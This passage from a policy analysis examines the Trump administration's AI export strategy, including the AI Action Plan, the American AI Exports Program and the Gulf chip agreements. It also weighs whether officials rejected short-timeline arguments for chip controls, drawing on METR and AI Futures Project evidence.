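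The comparison with mobile networks is weaker on switching costs. A telecoms company that has put Huawei equipment on thousands of masts cannot replace it cheaply. A company that uses an American chatbot over the internet can often move to a competitor by changing a few lines of code and testing the results. Chips are in between because of the software tied to them. The argument for entering a market first is therefore fairly strong for data centres and chips but much weaker for models, unless customers have built a lot of their own systems around a particular one.

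Buyers can also see the risk of becoming dependent. Chilukuri pointed out that publicly seeking "dominance" conflicts with asking allies to build on American technology, because foreign governments already worried about depending on American cloud companies. Geoff Gertz, also at CNAS, thought the administration's trade policy had made it harder for partners to trust the United States. A government that expects to be pressured later has a reason to keep a second supplier now, even a worse one, so American technology could be widely adopted with little lock-in.

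Hine and Floridi (2025) argue in *Winning the AI Race?* that the American and Chinese AI ecosystems depend on each other so heavily for rare earths and semiconductors that separating them may not be practical.

Even if every step holds, the process takes years, because companies have to order equipment, build data centres, train staff and write software before they become reluctant to switch. The Wilson Center summarised the plan's premise as a claim about benefits "for decades to come", a phrase that is not in the plan but fits its argument well. If decisive AI arrives in 2027, a loyal customer that an American company gains in 2028 will have little strategic importance.

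### The recommendations on exports and controls

The plan's third chapter, or "pillar", covers international diplomacy and security. Only one of its recommendations is about promoting exports. Seven are about export controls: two on enforcing chip controls, one on chip-making equipment and four on allies. The Diffusion Rule does not come up, and the word "diffusion" is used only in a positive sense, for the spread of American technology.

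*Trump's Plan for AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), called this a two-pronged strategy of promoting exports to allies while limiting rivals' access. The number of recommendations for each prong is a poor guide to which mattered more. Trump signed three executive orders on the day of the launch, of which one put the single export recommendation into effect and none dealt with chip controls.

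The table gives a rough judgement of how useful each recommendation would be under two assumptions about when decisive AI arrives.

| Recommendation | Within a year or two | Over decades |
|---|---|---|
| Export complete AI systems to allies | Low: customers have little time to become attached | High, if switching is costly |
| Enforce chip controls more strictly | High: it affects chips already in use | High while American chips are better |
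| Control parts for chip-making machines | Low: factories feel the effect later | High, unless China learns to make the parts |
| Align allies' controls | Low, except through threats | High: other controls leak without it |
| Test frontier models for security risks | High | Moderate to high |

The AI Action Plan calls for the Commerce Department to collect proposals from groups of companies for full-stack export packages, and for other agencies to help close the deals. The packages are open to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", provided that the deals meet American security requirements. This drops the Diffusion Rule's ranking of countries, which had offended Poland and Switzerland, but it still separates countries inside an American group from those outside it. The plan does not explain how a country joins or whether it can be expelled.

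The AI Action Plan recommends that agencies explore using location verification to confirm that advanced chips are not in forbidden countries. One method measures how long a chip takes to respond to a message from a server at a known location. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal must go both ways, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in mainland China. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls Creative Enforcement* (2025) reported that lawmakers from both parties already hoped to pass a bill on location verification. The method would help against the diversion that BIS had described in January. It would not help against remote access, because a chip in Malaysia responds in the same time whoever is renting it.

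The plan also calls for closer work with intelligence agencies and more inspections of buyers in countries where the risk of diversion is high. This is a change of emphasis from Sacks's remarks in Riyadh two months earlier, when he played down diversion. Those remarks were about Saudi Arabia, so they are compatible with the plan he signed, but the plan is based on the assumption that chips are being diverted somewhere.

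The recommendation on chip-making equipment would take the longest to have an effect. The United States and its allies already controlled the main machines needed to make advanced chips, but left many of the components uncontrolled, so a Chinese manufacturer could buy those and assemble its own machines. Controlling the components would limit how many chips Chinese factories could make in later years, without reducing the number available to Chinese developers in 2025. Ruby Scanlon of CNAS called such controls a logical next step against what she described as China's $43 billion effort to develop its own advanced lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon. She warned that acting without the other producing countries would cost American firms sales and research money. The Wilson Center found in August 2026 that the administration had yet to make major revisions to Biden's controls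 on either chips or chip-making equipment.

Allies make much of the chipmaking equipment, and the AI Action Plan urged them not to "backfill", meaning to sell China whatever American firms could not. If persuasion failed, it proposed using secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which underlies the American controls on foreign-made chips. Emily Kilcrease of CNAS thought allies were already well aware of these threats. She would have preferred more rewards, such as faster licensing. Gertz noted that allies were also unsure what they were being asked to join. The administration had recently reversed its position on restricting sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and this was hard to reconcile with the plan's call to deny adversaries access to advanced computing power.

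The recommendation to test frontier models is the only one explicitly based on a forecast. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio wrote that the most powerful systems might pose new national security risks "in the near future", including cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They assigned the testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was to work with the models' developers. The center is a Commerce Department body that Biden had founded as the AI Safety Institute.

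### The plan and the four premises

The critical-window argument assumes that decisive capabilities may arrive soon. The plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and it sets no deadline or finish line for the race. "Near future" appears twice, both in the passage about testing frontier models. A few other remarks look further ahead. For example, the plan cites the "vastly expanded capabilities" that AI could have in the future as a reason to build more secure data centres for the military. It also describes AI as being at an "early stage" and promises that it will complement American workers' jobs, not replace them. That promise is only weak evidence that the signatories did not expect AGI soon, because governments make such promises whatever they expect, and the plan also asks the Labor Department to prepare for a range of possible effects on jobs.

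The short deadlines around the plan concern the government's own work. The signatories described their goals as suitable for "near-term execution", and Kratsios expected agencies to carry them out within six to twelve months, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. CSET likewise found the document focused on near-term actions more than long-term vision. A government can be in a hurry to finish its list of tasks without believing that AI is about to change everything. (It was also optimistic. More than a year later, the Wilson Center counted seven of the plan's 103 recommendations as having produced a completed public output.)

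The AI Action Plan's forecast about frontier models is very close to the one BIS had used to justify the Diffusion Rule's limits on large clusters. The plan instead recommends that the government test American models, partly because they would show what adversaries will soon have. This reasoning assumes that the American lead is short, which is a modest version of the Diffusion Rule's premise about timing, but the plan does not connect it to its recommendations on chips.

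The next premise is that whoever leads when decisive capabilities arrive will gain large or lasting advantages. The signatories certainly expected large economic and military advantages and hoped they would last, but they thought these would come from the size of the ecosystem rather than from leading at a particular moment. Someone who believes this can accept that a Chinese company will match the best American model within months, so long as most of the world has already built on American technology.

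The plan keeps a weaker form of the premise that chips largely determine who leads. It calls advanced computing power "essential to the AI era" and describes denying it to adversaries as a matter of "geostrategic competition and national security". But its signatories treated electricity as at least as serious a constraint. They wrote that America's path to dominance depended on reversing the stagnation of its energy capacity since the 1970s, while China was rapidly building its grid. The wish to keep computing power from hostile armies also doesn't depend on when decisive AI arrives.

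The AI Action Plan does not estimate whether restrictions work quickly enough to matter. It proposes repairs to the existing controls, which suggests that the administration thought they had gaps but were worth having. Stricter enforcement could have an effect within months, while controls on components would take years.

### A race without a finish line

Critics of the plan objected to the race metaphor. In *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs in January 2026, the former Biden defence official Colin Kahl objected that the government was treating AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor", when China and the United States were on different paths to leadership. An essay in Lawfare argued that a race implies a finish line and AI competition has none. Burrows, in *Beyond the Space Race*, asked what the countries were supposed to be racing towards.

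Kahl's description is true of the space-race comparison but not of the rest of the text, which mentions no finish line and names the winners as "the United States and its allies". The lack of a finish line is a bigger problem for policy, because sacrifices are easier to justify when they are temporary. If decisive AI is two years away, the government can ask a chipmaker to give up two years of sales in China and an ally to accept limits for the same period. Without an end point, it has to justify those sacrifices again every year. The same is true of export subsidies, since a country that has the largest ecosystem this year could lose its lead the next. The Diffusion Rule had at least set its allocations through 2027, although BIS could have renewed them.

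American Global Strategies' *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, published in May 2026, offered a supporter's answer. It praised the plan as a bold start but called the race "a marathon, not a sprint", which would need a sustained national commitment. Although a marathon also has a finish line, the underlying point is reasonable, because countries compete for trade and military strength indefinitely and are not expected to name a date by which they will have won.

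The better version of this reply replaces the finish line with conditions for ending each policy. Denying China advanced chips stops being useful once Chinese factories can make enough comparable ones, and American companies no longer need federal help with exports once they can win the same contracts without it. A government that stated such conditions could defend an open-ended competition without committing itself to open-ended controls and subsidies. Under the plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would make some of the necessary measurements by assessing American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition. But the plan sets no result at which the government would loosen a control or stop promoting a sale.

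## The order to export the American AI stack and the programme it created

Trump put the AI Action Plan's recommendation on exports into effect with Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025). He ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies offer complete AI systems to foreign buyers as packages and the government helps to sell the packages it selects. Commerce named the first 33 in November 2026. By then, some of the largest planned exports of AI chips were going ahead outside the programme, under separate agreements with governments in the Persian Gulf.

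### What the order requires

In the order's purpose clause, Trump writes that AI will define economic growth, national security and competitiveness "for decades to come". He says the United States must lead in developing frontier AI and ensure that the rest of the world adopts American technologies, standards and "governance models". The order's stated policy is to preserve and extend American leadership and to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

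Trump's reasons for exporting would be just as good if no decisive capability arrived for thirty years, although the phrase "decades to come" is also consistent with one arriving soon. A technology could transform warfare in 2027 and still matter in 2050. The order's only deadlines are administrative, giving Commerce 90 days to set up the programme and companies at most 90 days to apply once Commerce called for proposals.

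Every package must cover five layers:

1. Hardware and infrastructure, including chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services.
2. Data pipelines and labelling systems, which collect and prepare the data that a model uses.
3. AI models and systems.
4. Security measures to protect those models and systems.
5. Applications for particular uses, such as healthcare, education or farming.

A proposal must also name its target countries or regions, explain who will build, own and operate the data centres, and list the federal help the companies want. The companies must comply with American export controls and investment rules and describe how much of the hardware is made in the United States.

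The secretary of commerce chooses the packages after consulting the secretaries of state, defense and energy and Kratsios, the White House science adviser. The State Department then coordinates the financing through the Economic Diplomacy Action Group, a committee of federal agencies. (Trump took this committee over from Biden, who had established it in June 2024.) The order cites the laws behind three existing sources of support:

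- The Export-Import Bank can lend to a foreign buyer of American goods. It can also guarantee a commercial loan, which means repaying the lender if the buyer defaults.
- The Development Finance Corporation can buy a share in a foreign project, lend alongside private investors, or insure them against political risks such as a government seizing the site.
- The Trade and Development Agency can pay for technical assistance and feasibility studies.

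Trump provided no new money for the programme, and the agencies have to use what Congress has already given them. Each still applies its own lending standards, so a package can win Commerce's approval and then fail to get a loan.

### The Gulf agreements

The administration had already tried a version of this approach in May 2025, when Trump toured the Gulf the same week BIS announced it would rescind the Diffusion Rule. The agreement with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) centred on a planned data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and American companies would operate much of it. Reuters reported at the time that the UAE might import 500,000 chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. According to the White House, the Emirati government promised stronger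 protection against chip diversion and agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE.

The Saudi arrangement was more of a deal between companies. Nvidia agreed to sell 18,000 of its newest chips to Humain, a new state-owned AI company, as the first part of an order that could reach several hundred thousand over five years. Both countries then had to wait for licences. In November 2025 Commerce authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. This was far fewer than officials and companies had mentioned in May.

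A year later, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (23 November 2026) set out the terms of a similar agreement in more detail. The deal lets Qatar import up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, with up to 100,000 for QAI, its national AI company, and up to 200,000 for data centres that American companies operate there. The security requirements cover physical and remote access to the chips and include "know your customer" checks, in which operators find out who is renting their computing power. BIS will monitor compliance.

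Commerce did not say which chips Qatar would buy, but it valued them at "tens of billions of dollars". Even $20 billion for 300,000 chips would be about $67,000 each, roughly twice the usual price of an H100, so most of them are probably newer models. If each has about 48,000 TPP, as in the CH++ estimate:

QAI's share: 100,000 × 48,000 = 4,800 million TPP

The whole deal: 300,000 × 48,000 = 14,400 million TPP

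The second figure is 18 times what the Diffusion Rule allowed a country like Qatar by default. But the rule also let each approved national company have up to 5,064 million TPP in one country by 2027, slightly more than QAI's share, and American cloud companies could have built in Qatar under their own authorisations. The chips Qatar buys in 2028 will be faster than those CH++ assumed, so the deal is probably more generous than this comparison suggests, but the rule could still have allowed QAI computing power of the same order of magnitude.

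The larger change is that Qatar negotiated its own cap on chips, whereas BIS had applied one formula to the whole second tier. The administration had dropped the tiers but still capped how many chips a country could buy.

Like the export programme, the Gulf agreements rely on American operators and security conditions to prevent diversion, but the buyers are very different. Qatar and the Emirates had money, electricity and a clear idea of what they wanted, and mainly needed Washington's permission. Commerce designed the programme for governments and companies that may also need a loan, a supplier for each layer of the stack and someone to assemble the system. Commerce announced the Qatar deal a week after naming the first export packages, without mentioning the programme.

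### From a consultation to a menu

Commerce launched the programme on 21 October 2025, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. This was exactly 90 days after the order, but there was nothing yet for companies to apply to. A week later, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025), Commerce asked the public how it should define the stack, how consortia should form, which markets they should target and what support they needed. It wanted answers by 28 November, then extended the consultation because companies had asked for more time, as the headlines in the International Trade Administration's *Press Releases* record. (The International Trade Administration is the part of Commerce that promotes exports.)

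The call for proposals followed in the spring, with applications open from 1 April to 30 June. In the announcement, the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), Under Secretary William Kimmitt said that continued American leadership in AI "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies".

Most of the programme's working rules come from this call, the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A "pre-set" consortium is a standing team that can supply all five layers but does not need a customer yet. American officials show its package to foreign buyers as part of a "menu". One American company, the anchor member, leads the team and submits the proposal. The largest supplier in each layer must also be a member.

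The order had asked companies only to describe how much of their hardware was American, but Commerce set a benchmark of 51 percent of the hardware's value. For example, if a package contains $100 million of hardware, of which $70 million is for chips made in Taiwan and $30 million is for entirely American hardware, American inputs and services must make up at least $21 million of the chips' value to meet the benchmark. The benchmark is more a strong preference than a rule, because Commerce can still accept a package that falls short.

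The requirements for models are stricter. Americans must normally own a majority of the company behind the model. A consortium can use a foreign open-weight model if a qualifying American company deploys and supports it, but Commerce won't accept open models from Chinese developers.

Commerce also makes an exception for "National Champion Enterprises", foreign companies that provide the models or the largest share of the hardware in a package for their own country. A French developer could thus supply the model in a package for France, but not in one for Morocco. Commerce reserves the exception for exceptional cases.

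Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). David Fogel, an assistant secretary of commerce, said this was three times what officials had expected and called the competition with China "a race America has to win", according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026), by the Indian news agency IANS. IANS also reported that officials worried about having too few staff to do the work.

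On 16 November 2026 Commerce named the first 33 consortia. Nineteen companies lead them, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026), so some lead more than one. More of the 78 applicants may still succeed, because Commerce called this a first group and rejected applicants can revise their proposals and try again. Commerce's *FAQs* list possible reasons for rejection, such as a criminal investigation into whether someone at a member company broke export controls.

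By this time Commerce was calling the scheme the American SI Exports Program. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term the administration had begun using instead of "AI". The new name is poor evidence that anyone at Commerce thought superintelligence was close, because the department uses the name for the same packages as before, including ordinary business software.

The selection also took longer than planned. Commerce had intended to decide within 60 days of finding an application complete, which meant about 20 September for applications that arrived on the last day. It named the first group eight weeks after that, almost 16 months after Trump signed the order. The delay is weak evidence of what officials expected from AI, including whether they expected to lose the American lead within a year or two, because governments are often slow even when they believe something is urgent.

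The U.S. Department of Commerce planned to start taking applications for a second kind of consortium, called "on-demand", on 30 November. Companies form these to pursue a specific deal, and each consortium needs to cover only the layers that deal requires, according to the programme's website.

The State Department runs a smaller parallel effort. In August 2026 it launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials under Pax Silica, its partnership with allies on the supply chains behind AI, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). The department had also signed more than 28 agreements on critical minerals by July. These efforts mostly aim to secure what companies need to make AI hardware, while Commerce's programme aims to sell the finished systems.

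### What Salesforce is offering

One of the 33 packages comes from Salesforce, a company best known for its customer management software. Stan (2026) describes its contents in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*.

| Layer | What the Salesforce package uses |
|---|---|
| Hardware and cloud | Hyperforce, Salesforce's cloud architecture, on US infrastructure |
| Data | Informatica, for data governance |
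| Models | Salesforce's own xGen models and models from other companies |
| Security | Required, but with no separate supplier named |
| Applications | AI agents that run on Salesforce's Agentforce platform |

Salesforce supplies most of this. It bought Informatica in 2025, so it controls the data layer as well as the applications, the cloud architecture and some of the models. Commerce sets no minimum number of members and lets one company supply several layers.

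Salesforce probably wouldn't own the data centre, because it designed Hyperforce to run on the infrastructure of large cloud companies such as Amazon, which own the buildings and the chips. A health ministry in Kenya, for example, could subscribe to AI agents that answer patients' questions, and it wouldn't have to buy any hardware. If the agents ran in an existing data centre abroad, no chips would have to enter Kenya.

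This affects which kinds of federal help would be useful. American diplomats could introduce Salesforce to the ministry and argue for its bid, and the Export-Import Bank might help finance a long contract. Faster review of export licences would make little difference unless the project required shipping new chips to Kenya. Equity investment and political risk insurance also suit a new data centre better than a subscription.

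Commerce promises a selected package at least one form of support when officials decide that support is in the American interest. Selection does not guarantee a licence, a loan, a customer or any particular kind of diplomatic help.

### Whether the sales would happen anyway

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned in June that the programme could become a way to approve deals that "industry would pursue anyway". They wanted the administration to treat it as economic statecraft, the use of trade and finance for foreign policy goals. If Salesforce would have won the Kenyan contract without help, the ambassador's time and the public loan gained the United States nothing, and could have gone to another deal where they might have changed the result.

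Some of the first selections fit this criticism. Salesforce told Stan that its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Armada (2026), which makes transportable, modular data centres, announced on 16 November that it would lead one of the packages. Four days earlier, EconoTimes' *Armada and Johnson Controls Start Continuous Data Center Production in Dublin* (2026) had reported that the first of its larger modules was going to Norway, as part of an order for five. Norway is a rich ally that could buy American chips with few limits even under the Diffusion Rule. One order does not show that Armada could win contracts without help in poorer countries or against a subsidised Chinese competitor.

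The same doubt applies to the administration's plan, reported in November 2026, to name about a dozen AI companies, including Nvidia, as American "national champions". The aim was to help them expand abroad and compete with Chinese rivals, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump to name dozen AI firms as 'national champions'*. The plan is separate from the similarly named exception for foreign companies. Nvidia has rarely had trouble finding foreign customers, but it has needed export licences from the government.

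Commerce had partly anticipated the problem. In its call for proposals, it said a package would generally have a stronger case in markets where buyers are choosing between American technology and that of a "country of concern" such as China, and where American involvement can "materially influence" the choice. Winter-Levy and Tawil's criticism implies a similar test, but Commerce published its version two months before their article.

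But companies do not have to pass this test. Commerce can select a package for any foreign market if it decides that doing so is in the national interest. It does not rank proposals against each other and says it will accept every one that meets that standard, so a company never has to show that its project needs help more than another company's. A simple improvement would be to require each consortium to name a contract it would probably lose without help. The on-demand phase is the natural place to start because those teams will already have a specific deal in mind.

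If the same number of licensing officers review applications linked to the 33 packages first, other exporters will wait longer. That delay may be worthwhile if the packages are in contested markets, but it is harder to justify if they mostly serve customers who had already decided to buy American.

Fogel treated the 78 applications as a sign of success. They show that American companies want to take part, which is unsurprising when applying is fairly cheap and the rewards include government help with sales. But they are almost no evidence of whether foreign buyers want the packages. Contracts that the selected consortia win against Chinese bids would be better evidence, but by early December 2026 the consortia had had less than three weeks to win any.

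### Whether buyers want the whole stack

A foreign government might want American chips but prefer a local company's applications, or a model that it can run without depending on a foreign supplier. Analysts at CNAS raised the worry about dependence when the AI Action Plan came out, and companies' advertising suggests that customers have raised it too. Armada, for example, calls itself a "Sovereign SI Infrastructure company", and "sovereign" in this industry usually means that a country or organisation keeps control of its own AI systems and data. There is some tension between selling that control and the programme's purpose of having other countries adopt American technology and standards, but the two are compatible if a buyer owns its American equipment and can run it without outside permission.

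Commerce has responded by loosening the full-stack requirement. A pre-set consortium must be able to supply all five layers, but customers don't have to buy them all. On-demand teams need to offer only the layers a customer wants, and foreign "champions" can replace American suppliers of hardware or models in their home markets. In an April statement from the International Trade Administration, Kimmitt still described the goal as a new generation of global AI infrastructure built on American "technology, standards, and values".

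This flexibility should make the packages easier to sell, but a buyer who takes only the chips will be less tied to American technology than one who takes the whole stack.

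## First reading: the critical-window argument was abandoned

The simplest explanation for the policy change is that the new officials did not expect decisive AI soon, so they saw no reason to keep restrictions meant to prepare for it. They would not have needed to rebut the Biden officials' argument in a press release, because they thought events had already disproved it.

This reading is right if the new policy makes sense without a short AGI timeline and the people behind it doubted that timeline. The policy does make sense without one, because the reasons given in the May 2025 press release, the AI Action Plan and the export order are equally valid whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2055. None of these texts gives a date for it. The doubts are harder to establish, because most officials did not discuss timing, and the two who were most explicit about it were posting on social media.

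### Sacks and the missing take-off

David Sacks, then White House special adviser for AI and crypto (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025), made the fullest argument in a post on X on 9 August 2025. He had signed the Action Plan less than three weeks earlier, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 two days before the post.

Sacks wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", in a passage that Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted. He meant the prediction of a "rapid take-off", in which an AI becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself. The improved version is better at research, so the next improvement comes sooner, and the company that started the process soon gets far ahead of everyone else.

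Sacks thought the opposite was happening. The leading models were "clustering around similar performance benchmarks", and they were specialising in different areas, such as coding or maths, instead of one becoming best at everything. Companies also kept overtaking each other with new releases, which he said shouldn't be possible if one of them had taken off. He did not deny that AI was improving, and he said the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". But he called the situation "Goldilocks" and dismissed both AGI and predictions of mass job losses as overhyped. Fortune (2025) placed him near the middle of the dispute about AI's economic effects, between Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was more relaxed, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who was more worried.

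Sacks's observations are good evidence that no company had taken off by August 2025, but much weaker evidence that none would later. The best-known take-off scenario of the time was *AI 2027*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Its decisive events come in 2027, more than a year after he declared the forecast wrong.

### From close substitutes to selling

Sacks was not writing about chip exports, but his view of AI progress leads fairly naturally to the administration's policy on them:

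1. AI improves in many small steps, and no company gets a lead that feeds on itself.
2. Competitors match each step within months, so the leading models remain close substitutes.
3. Being first with a capability therefore brings only a brief advantage, and no single moment decides the contest.
4. Chip restrictions may delay a rival by some months, but those months are not worth much.
5. Meanwhile, a country that cannot buy American systems will buy slightly worse ones from someone else.

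The United States should therefore worry less about who has the best model on a given day and more about whose technology the world uses.

Suppose export limits set a Chinese developer back by nine months. If a take-off happens during those months, the delay could be extremely valuable. If no take-off happens, the developer just releases its model in October instead of January. The government has gained very little, while American chipmakers have lost sales in every country where the limits applied.

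This argument is coherent, and it would justify dropping the Diffusion Rule even if BIS had counted chips correctly and chosen the right allies. But the evidence Sacks gave does not quite support it. He was impressed that "5 major American companies" were competing so closely, whereas the critical-window argument is about the gap between countries. Its second step could be true of the companies but not of the countries, because all five companies could be level with each other and two years ahead of China.

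The clustering even fits the Biden officials' view of chips. All five companies could buy or build large numbers of advanced chips. If computing power largely determines who leads, companies with similar access to it should end up with similar models, and companies without it should fall behind.

The conclusion also has a problem. If models are close substitutes, being first is less valuable, but so is winning a customer, who can easily switch. Chips and data centres are harder to switch, but Sacks was describing models.

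### Who denied a short timeline

An official who says that AGI is not coming soon has rejected the first premise of the critical-window argument. If an official doesn't mention AGI, they may have rejected the premise too, but they may also have no opinion or think that a press release about licensing is the wrong place to discuss it.

Sriram Krishnan, then the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, made the clearest denial. Around the time of Sacks's post, he wrote on X that the idea of imminent AGI had been proven wrong. Krishnan worked on chip exports and had publicly criticised the Diffusion Rule, so his doubts are more relevant than those of an official in another office.

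A lot depends on what Krishnan meant by "imminent". BIS had set its limits through 2027, and Jake Sullivan had talked about the next few years. To reject their argument, Krishnan needed to show that AGI was unlikely over that whole period. No model released in 2025 could have shown that, though a summer of disappointing releases might refute a prediction of AGI by Christmas.

Sacks's post mostly disputed the premise that whoever leads at the decisive time gains a large or lasting advantage. He called AGI overhyped but gave no date for it, and his evidence was all about whether one company would pull away from the others. Someone could agree with every observation in the post and still expect five companies to reach AGI within the same few months of 2027. Krishnan disputed the premise about timing instead, and neither argument depended on denying that chips matter.

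Sacks returned to the theme in January 2026, warning that pessimism about AI could cost America the race, Fortune (2026) reported. This fits his August post, because pessimistic voters and regulators mainly threaten how widely a country builds and uses AI. Pessimism would be an odd main worry if he expected one laboratory to decide the race within months.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, is the third person whose views might settle the matter, but he has mostly talked about other things. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), he told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 about AI's opportunities for growth and science, argued against new international bodies that could constrain innovation, and described American work on testing models and promoting exports. None of this requires a view on when AGI will arrive.

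Two of Trump's executive orders fit the reading less well. In November 2025 he launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up scientific research with AI. In the order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, he wrote that America was "in a race for global technology dominance" in developing AI, and he compared the urgency of the effort to that of the Manhattan Project, a clear example of a race in which timing mattered. But presidents often invoke the Manhattan Project, and Trump was calling for faster science rather than tighter limits on chips.

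The other order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), dates from June. In its opening section, Trump repeated that his administration refused to "stifle this innovation" with burdensome regulation, much as BIS had put it a year earlier. But he also wrote that advanced AI capabilities "introduce new national security considerations" that require agencies to act together. He was describing a present concern, not making a forecast. Still, an administration that thought AI was a normal technology spreading over decades would have had less reason to raise that concern.

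The table sets these statements beside the earlier ones.

| Date | Speaker or text | Office | On timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Vance, Paris speech | Vice president | No forecast; likens AI to the steam engine |
| May 2025 | Rescission press release | BIS | Nothing |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio | No date for AGI; possible new security risks "in the near future" |
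| July 2025 | Export order | President | Importance "for decades to come" |
| August 2025 | Sacks, post on X | Special adviser for AI and crypto | Denies a take-off; calls AGI overhyped; no date |
| 2025 | Krishnan, post on X | Senior policy adviser on AI | Denies that AGI is imminent |
| November 2025 | Genesis Mission order | President | Urgent, but no forecast of AGI |
| June 2026 | Order on AI innovation and security | President | Advanced AI already raises security concerns |
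| September 2026 | Kratsios, UN Security Council | Science adviser | No forecast in Wiley's summary |

The denials come from informal posts by Sacks and Krishnan, and the formal texts that agencies have to follow contain none. The posts still have some value as evidence, since both men helped make the policy and had little reason to feign doubts about AGI. But they wrote them after BIS had announced the rescission in May, so the posts are better evidence of what the two men believed than of why the government acted.

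Neither man's view explains the administration's later decisions as easily. Krishnan left the White House in 2026. Sacks's old job appears to have been empty by late September, when Trump was "very close" to naming an AI czar, according to a Deadline headline quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November.

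### The pace of progress since August 2025

The evidence about AI progress has changed a great deal since Sacks and Krishnan wrote. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its tasks, mostly software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

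Going from one hour to 27 takes almost five doublings. Over 20 months, that is one doubling every 4.2 months, a little slower than METR's own estimate, though the comparison is rough because the tasks changed. METR also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation, and that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

The AI Futures Project responded to similar evidence in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). The update's forecasters all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress a lot. Previously, even the forecaster with the shortest timeline gave only a 50 percent chance of it arriving before 2029. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

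This makes Krishnan's claim look weak. Forecasts can be wrong, and these forecasters have long expected faster progress than most people. But nobody can reasonably say that early AGI has been disproven when tasks of a day or more have come within reach in under two years.

Sacks's position is harder to assess, because he granted that AI was improving and denied only that one company would pull far ahead. METR measures how good the best public models are, not how far they lead their competitors, so its result is compatible with the clustering and overtaking that Sacks described. The AI Futures Project's forecast bears on his claim more directly. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab, which is how a take-off would begin. But that estimate is also compatible with AI speeding up research at every lab by about the same amount, with no lab pulling ahead.

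Faster progress does matter for the value of a lead, even without a take-off. Assume that a follower improves at the same rate as the leader but stays a fixed number of months behind. Then:

Leader's time horizon ÷ follower's time horizon = 2^(lead in months ÷ doubling time in months)

On the eve of the Diffusion Rule, a White House official put the American lead over China at six to 18 months. When METR first published its measure in March 2025, it estimated a doubling time of about seven months. The same lead is worth much more at the newer rate:

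| American lead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 18 months | 5.9 times | 32 times |

If the leader is at 27 hours, or more than three working days, a follower six months behind would be at about eight and a half hours, or one working day. A follower 18 months behind would be at about 50 minutes.

These ratios should not be taken too literally. A model that can handle tasks three times as long is not three times as useful to an army, and a real follower might catch up by copying, stealing weights or finding better algorithms. But the ratios do show a gap in the argument from gradual progress. Progress without sudden jumps can still be fast, and if it is fast enough, a competitor that stays only six months behind can be badly outclassed the whole time.

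The lead could also grow. Once AI does most AI research, the number of researchers a lab has depends partly on how many chips it has to run them. A country with ten times as many chips could run about ten times as many copies of an equally efficient researcher. Whether this would produce a decisive lead depends on how much the extra copies add and how quickly rivals learn what they found, and neither publication settles that. Still, it would make the Biden officials' premise about chips more important as timelines shorten.

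None of this counts against the reading, which is about what officials believed, not whether they were right. If anything, their behaviour in late 2026 supports it. Commerce named its first export packages within a week of the new forecast, after applicants had spent months preparing them under the same rules. No one could expect the department to redesign the programme in that time, but rapid progress had been visible all year. Trump had responded to it in June with an order on security, yet he did not change the reasons for exporting, as one would expect if those reasons had never depended on slow progress.

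It also makes this reading less interesting. An official can set the critical-window argument aside because he thinks AGI is far off, or because he has a different argument that holds no matter when AGI arrives. Krishnan's post is evidence that he, at least, had the first reason, but the formal texts fit the second better.

### "Super intelligence"

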